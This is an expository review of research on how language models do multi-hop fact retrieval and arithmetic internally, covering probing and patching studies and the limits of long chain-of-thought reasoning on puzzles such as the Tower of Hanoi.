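When models fail, they often fail at the second hop. Pan and colleagues report that Llama 2 models reliably recalled the bridge but often did not use it. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) examined questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon, and traced many errors to the model finding the bridge in too late a layer. Copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, which leaves more layers for the second lookup, could correct these errors.

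### Facts learned separately

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out shortcuts by teaching existing models new facts. They invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" The other 243 were for testing. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they didn't.

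Storing the two facts in the wrong order, with the second in a lower layer than the first, could not explain a complete failure. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck. Balesni and colleagues tested the explanation anyway by training Llama to store the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts higher up, and it still scored at chance. They also added a training target that rewarded Llama for representing the bridge halfway through the question. It learned to do this for the pairs in training but not for new ones.

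The models did better when the two facts had appeared together. Llama answered some questions correctly if both facts were in the same training document, or if the prompt contained them among ten unrelated pairs. The same-document result is weaker evidence of two separate lookups, because training on both facts in one document may let a model connect Russ directly with Showing.

The clearest success came from combining an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It recalled more than 99% of the invented facts but only about 65% of the real ones, so its score could hardly have exceeded 65%. No document connected the invented people with the answers, so this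 is good evidence that the model retrieved one fact and used it to find another.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model represents the bridge differently as an answer than as the start of a new lookup. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to output Hay but doesn't prepare it to use Hay as an input. This fits Zhang and colleagues' findings about the upper layers, and Wang and Sun proposed a similar mismatch to explain the reversal curse. But this mismatch alone doesn't explain why one real fact is enough. Scala appears in many pretraining sentences, both as an answer and as a subject, which may have given the model a more flexible representation of it.

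The invented data may also have contained too few two-hop facts, relative to single facts, for the models to learn the rule. It had at most 0.5 two-hop facts per single fact, compared with 7.2 inferred facts per atomic fact in Wang and colleagues' main run. Balesni and colleagues mention this limitation but did not test other ratios.

### Two and three hops in large models

By early 2026, large models could combine real facts much more often. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt tested questions such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + (atomic number of Rubidium))?" The table gives the percentage of correct answers without written steps. Where two scores appear, the second is for prompts that also contained the numbers 1 to 300 as filler tokens.

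| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 → 31 | 5 → 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 → 60 | 18 → 34 |

Missing knowledge accounts for few of the errors. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could reason first. The Gemini scores are less certain. Greenblatt estimated a little under a 10% chance that unreported reasoning had greatly inflated them.

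Two questions that Leo Gao posed in 2023 show how much difficulty a final lookup adds. Gao expected future models to keep struggling to combine facts without written steps. One question asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 attempts. The other asked for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which is lead (76 + 6 = 82). Opus 4.5 failed in all 128 attempts, while Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% without.

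Greenblatt found the same gap in larger sets of similar questions. When the answer was the sum of two recalled numbers, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 89.0%. When the models had to turn the sum into the name of an element, they scored 7.3% and 36.0%. Recalling two numbers to add resembles Wang and colleagues' comparison task, but naming the element requires another lookup after the addition. The small transformers failed at that kind of step when the fact was isolated.

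The choice of facts also changed the scores. On a two-hop set limited to better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%, perhaps because the set left out questions about award winners, a topic on which Gemini seems unusually accurate. On four-hop questions, every model that Greenblatt tested scored at or near chance.

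## What happens inside the model during arithmetic, 2024–2026

Test scores alone can't show whether a model computes each intermediate value or reaches the right answer by a shortcut. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers tried to find out by examining models' activations during arithmetic. They learned most about single additions, though even there they disagreed about whether a model follows one method or combines many small rules.

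### Reading and changing activations

A probe can recover a value from a model's activations only if it is designed for the form in which the model represents that value. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) compared several kinds of probe for predicting the first digit of a model's answer. The probes used activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, taken just before it answered additions such as 327 + 471. A probe that turned the activations into a single number and rounded it did badly in every layer. One that projected them onto a plane and read the digit from the angle, like a clock with ten hours, reached about 92% accuracy in the last few layers. Much larger probes did no better, which suggests that the model arranges digits in a circle.

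The model got about half of these additions wrong, but probes trained to predict the correct first digit, rather than the one the model wrote, were right more than 90% of the time. The probes might have learned to add the numbers themselves, so Sun and colleagues also tested probes at layer 5. These recovered the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy but could not recover the sum, which they should have been able to do if probes were doing the addition. More likely, later layers contain partial, noisy information about the correct answer, and the probes use it better than the model does.

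A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the value. Activation patching tests whether it does. The researcher runs the model on one problem and saves its activations, then runs it on a second problem with a different answer. In a third run, the researcher repeats the second problem but replaces some of the activations with those saved from the first. If the answer changes, the replaced activations carried information that the model was using. A related test, ablation, sets activations to zero or to their average and measures how much accuracy falls.

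Researchers also use the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into tokens to give a rough view of the answer the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

### Numbers as positions on circles

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 48-layer GPT-2 XL on sums of numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model got 99.7% of new sums right. Between layers 20 and 30, the logit lens rarely gave the exact answer but often gave a number within 10 of it. The model approximated the sum first and refined it in later layers.

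For 15 + 93, some layers raised the scores of all numbers near the correct answer, 108. Others raised the scores of numbers that have the same remainder as 108 when divided by a given number. Layer 33, for example, promoted even numbers, which have the same remainder as 108 when divided by 2. Each of these effects is roughly a wave across the possible answers. A wave with period 2 peaks at every even number, and a wave with period 10 can peak at 98, 108 and 118.

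Short waves help tell nearby numbers apart because long waves are nearly flat at the top. If a wave with period 520 peaks at 108, its height at 109 is 99.99% of the maximum, so it barely distinguishes the two numbers. A wave with period 10 drops to 81% one step from its peak, and a wave with period 2 drops to its lowest point. Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of the five strongest waves in the model's output was enough to identify 108. Performance didn't suffer when they filtered the long waves out of the attention output, or the short waves out of the small networks that follow attention. So attention mainly handled remainders, and the small networks mainly handled approximate size.

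These waves came from the model's earlier training on ordinary text. A model of the same design that learned addition from scratch developed no short waves and was less accurate. It learned to add perfectly when given the pretrained model's embeddings, which are the activations that represent each token at the input to the first layer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning them. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively. Kantamneni and Tegmark described each number *a* by nine quantities: *a* itself, plus cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each period places the number on a circle, and increasing *a* stretches the circles into a kind of helix.

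To add two numbers, the model can then add their angles, as one might turn the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59 the angles are:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | An odd number |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | A number ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

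The last circle nearly determines the answer by itself, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would change the answer to 94 or 96. On the circle with period 10, they are 36° apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use the circles because adding the plain values would be more vulnerable to noise.

In the 28-layer model GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices representing the two numbers being added to the last token. The feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into the answer.

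The patching results support this account for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations for one number with a helical approximation built from only the nine quantities. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 6.13 for nine components chosen by a standard statistical method. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. When the task was to multiply by 1.5, the helix raised the score by only 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real activations and 6.65 for the standard method. Models therefore probably represent numbers in other ways too.

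The central step, computing the new angle, is still unexplained. The identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y would give that angle, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where or how GPT-J does this calculation.

### Many narrow rules

GPT-J and Pythia look less orderly when examined one neuron at a time. Each neuron, a single unit in one of the small networks, becomes active for certain inputs and then adds a fixed pattern to the token's activations. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in these two models and two sizes of Llama 3, using all four basic operations.

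Researchers used patching to find the circuit, the parts of the model that do the arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last token, where the feed-forward networks in the upper half of the model computed the answer. A probe could read the answer at that token from layer 16 of 32 onwards. When the researchers replaced activations outside the circuit with their averages, the circuit retained 96% of the model's performance. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the calculation.

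Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one simple rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 becomes active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to an even first number or to a number within a certain range. No single neuron identifies the correct answer, 158, but together they give it the highest score. The researchers called this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

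The researchers then disabled all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy, which had averaged 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell more on problems to which the rule applied. The model could still solve many of those problems because other rules also supported the correct answer. Disabling the neurons for several rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons for irrelevant rules.

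The model usually had enough rules even when it made a mistake. Slightly more neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but those neurons supported the correct answer a little less. In Pythia, the rules accumulated gradually during training, without the sudden change that Wang and colleagues saw in grokked models. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that Pythia had used a different method earlier in training.

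"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concluded that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorisation, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an algorithm. The two accounts may partly describe the same process. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's terms, a neuron that responds to even results is detecting position on the circle with period 2, which separates odd from even numbers, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 is detecting approximate size. They modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as sums of waves, which gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs.

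A general method should carry over to unfamiliar numbers, while a collection of rules should work only where training has formed the necessary rules. Neither experiment settles which is the case, because both used numbers short enough to be single tokens. Gemma splits numbers into digits and needs further steps to combine them. Nikankin and colleagues caution that such models may work differently.

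### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, does the same kind of addition. They broke its activations down into features, which are patterns that become active when the text has a recognisable property, and followed how one feature affects the next.

For 36 + 59, the model works along two paths at once. The first estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding a number near 57 leads to one for adding numbers near 36 and 60, which leads to one for a sum near 92. The second path works out the last digit exactly. The model detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and a feature that works like an entry in an addition table gives a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

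At school, children add 6 and 9, write the 5 and carry 1 to the tens. The model has no separate carrying step, because its estimate of the sum's size already makes 95 more likely than 85. But when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from human explanations, separately from learning to add. A model's description of its own method is therefore weak evidence about what happens in its layers.

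The model also uses the addition-table feature for 6 and 9 in problems that aren't written as sums. For example, the feature becomes active when the model predicts the year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. The year before the first volume is 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

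The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 make the answer 9 more likely. Other features detect that the expression continues and pass the 9 to the multiplication, so the model answers 27.

### First the expression, then the arithmetic

In a word problem, the model must also decide which operation to use. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this choice separately from the arithmetic. One of their problems asks how much Weng earns for 50 minutes of work at $12 an hour. In different versions, the model must solve the whole problem, evaluate 12 × (50/60), or write that expression without evaluating it. In a fourth version, letters replace the numbers.

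The table shows how much writing out steps improved accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B.

| Task | Answer for Weng | Gain from written steps (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the word problem | 10 | 62.8 |
| Evaluate the expression | 10 | 58.7 |
| Write the expression with numbers | 12 × (50/60) | 17.6 |
| Write the expression with letters | x × (y/60) | 6.7 |

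Without written steps, the models were much better at forming expressions than at evaluating them. When letters replaced the numbers, Llama 3 8B wrote 45.7% of the expressions correctly, and the largest Qwen model wrote 76.8% correctly. Cheng and colleagues concluded that arithmetic was the main obstacle to answering immediately. In 2022, by contrast, Wei and colleagues found that writing only an equation did not help LaMDA, which suggested that much of the difficulty was in understanding the story.

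The comparison favours the expressions, however, because writing an expression gives the model many forward passes and writing a short number gives it only one or two. The result also depends on the number of operations. On SVAMP, where each problem needs only one operation, even Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights did well at evaluating expressions, often better than at forming them.

Cheng and colleagues then used patching to see whether a model forms the expression internally when it has to give the answer immediately. They took a story that required 5 + 3 and another that required 11 − 7, and copied activations at the last token from the first to the second. In Llama 3 8B, the effect depended on the layer:

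- At layers 13 and 14, copying made 18 more likely, which is 11 + 7. The operation had reached the last token, but the numbers had not.
- At layers 15 and 16, the answer moved towards 8, because the copied activations now included the numbers 5 and 3.
- At layer 18, where the model computes the result, copying gave 8 almost every time.

The 18 is strong evidence that the model combined an operation from one story with numbers from the other, because it isn't the answer to either story. When the researchers copied subtraction from a story with letters ("x − y") into a 5 + 3 problem, the answer changed from 8 to 2. The two Qwen models they examined went through the same stages in later layers.

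These results mostly concern problems with one operation. In Llama 3 8B, the first result appears at the last token only after more than half of the layers, which leaves little room for another calculation there. The model solved 16.5% of the two-operation stories, too few for the researchers to analyse. A model can avoid running out of layers by computing earlier results while it is still reading.

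### Chains of equations and the subtraction shortcut

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 design to do multi-step arithmetic without written steps. Each problem was a chain of one to five additions and subtractions, such as a=4+6, d=a+5, c=1+d. All arithmetic was modulo 23, so every value was a single token. The model had to give the last value immediately.

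When the equations always appeared in the order of calculation, the model solved every new problem of up to five steps. It also scored 99% on six-step problems and nearly 90% on seven-step ones, although it had never trained on chains that long. Patching showed that the calculation moved to higher layers with each equation. Each equation took six tokens, and when the researchers limited attention to the last six tokens, the model failed completely. Its accuracy recovered quickly once attention reached slightly further back, to where the model held the previous result.

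Shuffling the equations during training changed what the model learned. It still solved every two-step problem but only about 40% of five-step ones, even when the test equations were in order. Most of its mistakes involved equations that subtracted a variable. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a chain that ends in b:

- If m=16−5, z=m−11 and b=z+22, then m is 11, z is 0 and b is 22. The model can skip m and z and take the numbers with their signs, since 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 is also 22.
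- If the second equation is z=11−m, then z is still 0 and b is still 22. But the same shortcut gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44, or 21 modulo 23.

The shortcut works in any order and needs little serial depth, because the model can add all the numbers in parallel. It fails in the second case because subtracting m reverses the signs of the numbers that make up m, so the correct sum is 22 + 11 − 16 + 5. A model could still add these in parallel, but it would first have to work out which signs to reverse.

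Patching supports this explanation. When a number was added to or subtracted from a variable, only activations at the numbers and at the output affected the answer, as expected if the model skips the variables. When the model had to subtract the variable, activations at the variable also affected the answer.

In further experiments by Lin and colleagues, the evidence that models generally use shortcuts was more mixed than the paper's title suggests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on shuffled five-step problems, by the number of equations that subtract a variable. Guessing would score about 4%.

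| Model | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, trained from scratch | 90 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-2 Medium, pretrained on text | 100 | 90 | 83 | 35 | 8 |
| The same, with many more training problems | 100 | 100 | 95 | 81 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pretrained on text | 100 | 89 | 81 | 74 | 61 |

Lin and colleagues argue that more data does not fix the underlying flaw, because it helps mainly with problems of familiar length. But a model that only added the numbers with their written signs could not score 61% when four equations subtract a variable, so pretraining and extra data must have taught the larger models at least part of the correct method.

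Large models from 2024 had the same weakness. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. The model did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. The order of the equations made little difference to its accuracy, which also fits the shortcut.

### When the answer appears

A model that will write out its steps has less need to compute the answer in advance. Kudo and colleagues used probes to recover intermediate values from Qwen2.5-7B on five types of problem. They counted a value as determined at the first token where a probe in any layer was more than 90% accurate. Every value that took at least one operation and mattered to the answer passed this threshold only after the model had started to write. For distractors, which didn't affect the answer, probe accuracy never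 exceeded 44%.

Their patching results match the probe results. They swapped activations between two problems of the same form with different answers, four layers and one equation at a time. Swaps in the original problem rarely changed the final answer, but swaps in the written steps often did. Probes had sometimes found the 5 in B=2+3 while the model was reading the problem, but changing the activations there had almost no effect on the 5 it later wrote. The model apparently recalculated the value from the equation it had just copied. Some of the other models relied slightly more on what they had computed while reading.

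For these problems, then, the model uses the written steps to work out its answer, not to justify one it already has. This doesn't hold for every kind of question. Kudo and colleagues cite work by Kyle Cox in which probes could predict a model's answers to some questions, including ones about sports, before it had written anything. Recalling a fact may be enough to answer such questions. Early prediction was much harder for Cox's multi-step logic problems.

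Qwen2.5-7B can also do one-operation arithmetic internally, even though probes often detect the answer late. When Cheng and colleagues made the model answer one-operation stories immediately, it began the arithmetic at around layer 22. Yet Kudo and colleagues' probes often missed a one-operation result in the same model before it began to write. Perhaps the model had not computed the result because the task did not require it yet, or had stored it in a form too complicated for the probes to read.

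### Real values or a patchwork of rules

This evidence could mean that a model computes intermediate values and uses them in the next step, or that it has many rules that together usually favour the right answer. The evidence for rules is strong within a single operation, but many rules can together produce an intermediate value that the next step uses. In (4 + 5) × 3, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku gets the 9 from something like an addition table and then multiplies it.

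To test whether the model they had trained on ordered equations computed intermediate values, Lin and colleagues used equations that reach the same value from different numbers. In both a=4+6, d=a+5 and a=4+1, d=a+10, the value of d is 15, but a is 10 in the first version and 5 in the second. When they copied activations from the second version into the first, the effect on the answer faded after the second equation. When the copied version gave d a different value, the effect continued. Later steps therefore depended on the value of d and hardly at all on the numbers used to calculate it, which is what one would expect if the model had computed d. If it had been adding up all the original numbers at the end, changes to them should have kept their effect.

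Another test uses problems on which a shortcut and the real steps give different answers. Problems with subtracted variables work well for this. The model trained on ordered equations did almost as well on these as on problems without subtracted variables, but accuracy collapsed in the model trained from scratch on shuffled equations. Models of the same design can therefore learn either the shortcut or the real steps, depending on their training data.

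Pan and colleagues describe similar contrasts outside arithmetic. A small transformer trained to find paths through a tree worked backwards from the goal, climbing one level per layer, and used a simpler rule when it ran out of layers. In another experiment, pretrained models produced plausible guesses when the prompt contained distractors, but after fine-tuning they retrieved the intermediate facts in sequence.

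Patching requires access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. For closed models such as GPT-4o, outside researchers have to infer how the model does arithmetic from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

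## Long written reasoning and its limits, 2024–2026

Most of the models described so far wrote a few short steps before the answer or none. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open model of the same kind. These reasoning models can carry out much longer calculations than a single forward pass allows. But they still fail once problems grow large enough, and researchers disagree about why.

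### How reinforcement learning lengthened the reasoning

Earlier models learned to write steps by imitating solutions, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to check the final answer. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program compares each answer with the correct one. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. Over many problems, this favours ways of writing that lead to right answers, including ones nobody demonstrated, such as going back to check a result. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, credit R1 with showing that this kind of training could produce a model that matched o1.

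Longer reasoning gives the model more forward passes, and so more serial steps, as the theorems on written steps predict. The text also keeps intermediate values exactly as the model wrote them. The model can also abandon a bad approach or choose an easier one. For example, in *LLM Mental Math*, OpenAI's o3-mini multiplied 1,234,567 by 8,901,234 after rewriting the second number as 9,000,000 − 98,766.

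Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured the gain from written reasoning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned each five-letter word a whole number from −99 to 99, and the model had to add up the values of a list of words. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four words when answering directly, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100.

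A shallow circuit can add a list of numbers, so models might learn to do this without written steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test by having models multiply chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which probably requires a deeper circuit. None of the models could multiply even two matrices without written steps, but with reasoning they multiplied much longer chains.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that models of the o1 and R1 generation benefited from longer reasoning only up to the lengths they had reached in training. If a model had trained with at most 100,000 tokens per problem, a million tokens would help it no more than 100,000. Tillman thinks companies have begun to overcome this limit in the past year, though perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies don't publish how much reasoning their models did in training.

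### Calculation and recall

In 2024 Sprague and colleagues compared direct answers with chain-of-thought across many tasks and found that written steps helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the two methods gave almost the same accuracy unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign.

Reasoning can still help models recall simple facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on factual questions with reasoning on and off. Most questions needed only one fact, such as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With reasoning on, all three models were more likely to find the right answer at least once in up to 100 attempts. Reasoning did not clearly help more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, so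 breaking the question into parts can't explain most of the gain.

Part of the gain came from the extra tokens alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. This raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions, compared with 27.9% with its own reasoning, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other, compared with 56.9%. Writing the phrase only once helped less, which suggests that the model was using the extra positions to compute. But over many attempts, meaningless text never fully matched real reasoning.

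The rest of the gain came from related facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong person when asked directly for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues then switched reasoning off and put the facts the model had recalled into the prompt, leaving out any that gave away the answer. The model again answered correctly, but meaningless text of similar length did not help.

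Recalling facts this way is risky because they may be wrong. On one set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question.

### How small errors add up

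Each step in a long chain of reasoning could go wrong. Suppose that each step is right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and that one uncorrected error ruins the answer. Then all n steps are right with probability p<sup>n</sup>. Setting p<sup>n</sup> = s shows that the probability of success falls to a chosen level s after n = ln s / ln p steps.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
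|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Dziri and colleagues used this kind of calculation to argue that long solutions must fail. Sinha and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. A small gain in single-step accuracy, from 99% to 99.9%, lets a model complete solutions ten times as long.

Both conclusions assume that nothing corrects an error. A model that corrects its own errors can complete much longer calculations than its raw error rate suggests. For example, if a model gets 99% of steps right before checking, then checks every step and corrects nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand still contains an error. Success over 100 steps then rises from 37% to about 90%. Real gains may be smaller, because checking uses extra tokens and can introduce new mistakes.

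The other assumption, that accuracy stays constant, also fails, and this time real results can be worse than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models one word per turn and asked for the running total each time, without any reasoning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

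Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. Models made more new errors when more of the earlier answers were wrong. Models with over 200 billion weights performed well over 100 turns when the earlier answers were all correct, but earlier errors still made them less accurate. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text will also continue a pattern of mistakes.

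Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why. Telling models to check themselves worked less well. Some ran out of room for text sooner, and others made arithmetic errors while checking.

When using reasoning and given the whole list at once, GPT-5 could add 2,176 values with at least 80% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 9,750 additions. All four models are from 2025, and the task is very simple.

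### The dispute over puzzles

In June 2025 Shojaee and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning models have a more basic weakness. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could gradually increase. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

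The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3, and tested o3-mini. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models while using fewer tokens. On harder puzzles, the reasoning models scored higher. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, both kinds of model scored almost zero.

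Two further results suggested that accumulated slips were not the only cause of failure. The reasoning models wrote less as the puzzles neared the size at which they began to fail, although most had plenty of tokens left. They also failed at about the same size of Tower of Hanoi when the prompt contained the full procedure for solving it.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the tests had confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. Some models had cut their lists of moves short, with a note that this was to save space. When asked for a program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although the solution has 32,767 moves. But Lawsen ran only a few trials, and such programs are so common in textbooks that a model may have memorized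 one.

Lawsen also found that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With room for three people in the boat, the puzzle is solvable only for up to five pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the same limit. The Apple team had included larger numbers of pairs and counted every attempt at those puzzles as a failure.

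Shojaee and colleagues accepted this point and limited the analysis to fewer than six pairs. The models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards anyway, and the three-pair puzzle takes 11 moves. The researchers rejected the argument about length because, with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before any limit on output. Lawsen agrees in the corrected version that the failures begin well before the token limit. Lawsen suggests that models stop early because they wrongly estimate how much they can write, but this can't explain an illegal move in the middle of a list.

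Small random errors explain more of the pattern. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, its success falls off like this:

| Disks | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 |
| Chance of a perfect solution | 73% | 53% | 28% | 8% | 0.6% | 0.003% |

Plotted against the number of disks, accuracy seems to collapse suddenly, although the model is equally reliable on each move at every puzzle size. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea more directly by asking models for only the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks labelled in random order so that memorised solutions would not help. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted the pattern that accumulating small errors would produce.

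This account doesn't explain everything the Apple team found. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve, which a constant error rate would not predict. It also solved a 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed the 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect River Crossing is rarer in training data. River Crossing also requires a search for legal moves, whereas the Tower of Hanoi has a fixed procedure. The drop in reasoning length might reflect the limit Tillman describes, since all these models belong to the early generation.

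### A proposed horizon of 19 to 31 steps

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured this limit in *The Deterministic Horizon*. Their main test gave a model a shuffled list of 8, 12 or 16 items and asked it to put them in a given order by swapping neighbouring items, writing out the whole list after every swap. A puzzle's difficulty was the smallest number of swaps that could solve it. The table shows the difficulty at which each model's accuracy fell to 50%, and its accuracy on puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, first with written reasoning and then with a program that finds the solution.

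| Model | Swaps at 50% accuracy | Written reasoning | Solver program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19 | 17% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 18% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 28% | 90% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23 | 30% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 31% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 35% | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 25% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28 | 28% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 28 | 37% | 92% |
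| o3 | 29 | 38% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 40% | 93% |
| o3-mini | 31 | 42% | 94% |

Guo and colleagues replace the constant error rate with one that rises along the chain. For GPT-4o, they estimate an error rate of 2% at the start, plus 0.1 percentage points for each further step. The chance of an error-free chain of d steps is at most about exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²). At 30 steps this bound is 35%, and GPT-4o scored 34%. The bound falls to 50% at 22 steps, compared with about 35 steps if the error rate stayed at 2%.

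They attribute the rise to attention, which spreads more thinly over the text as the chain grows, and conclude that the limit comes from the transformer design. In the five open models they examined, attention did spread out as accuracy fell. But both change with the length of the chain, so the correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 perfect solutions, which improved its accuracy on the longer puzzles by only 0.9 percentage points. However, a test on one small model with a modest amount of data isn't enough to establish what training could achieve.

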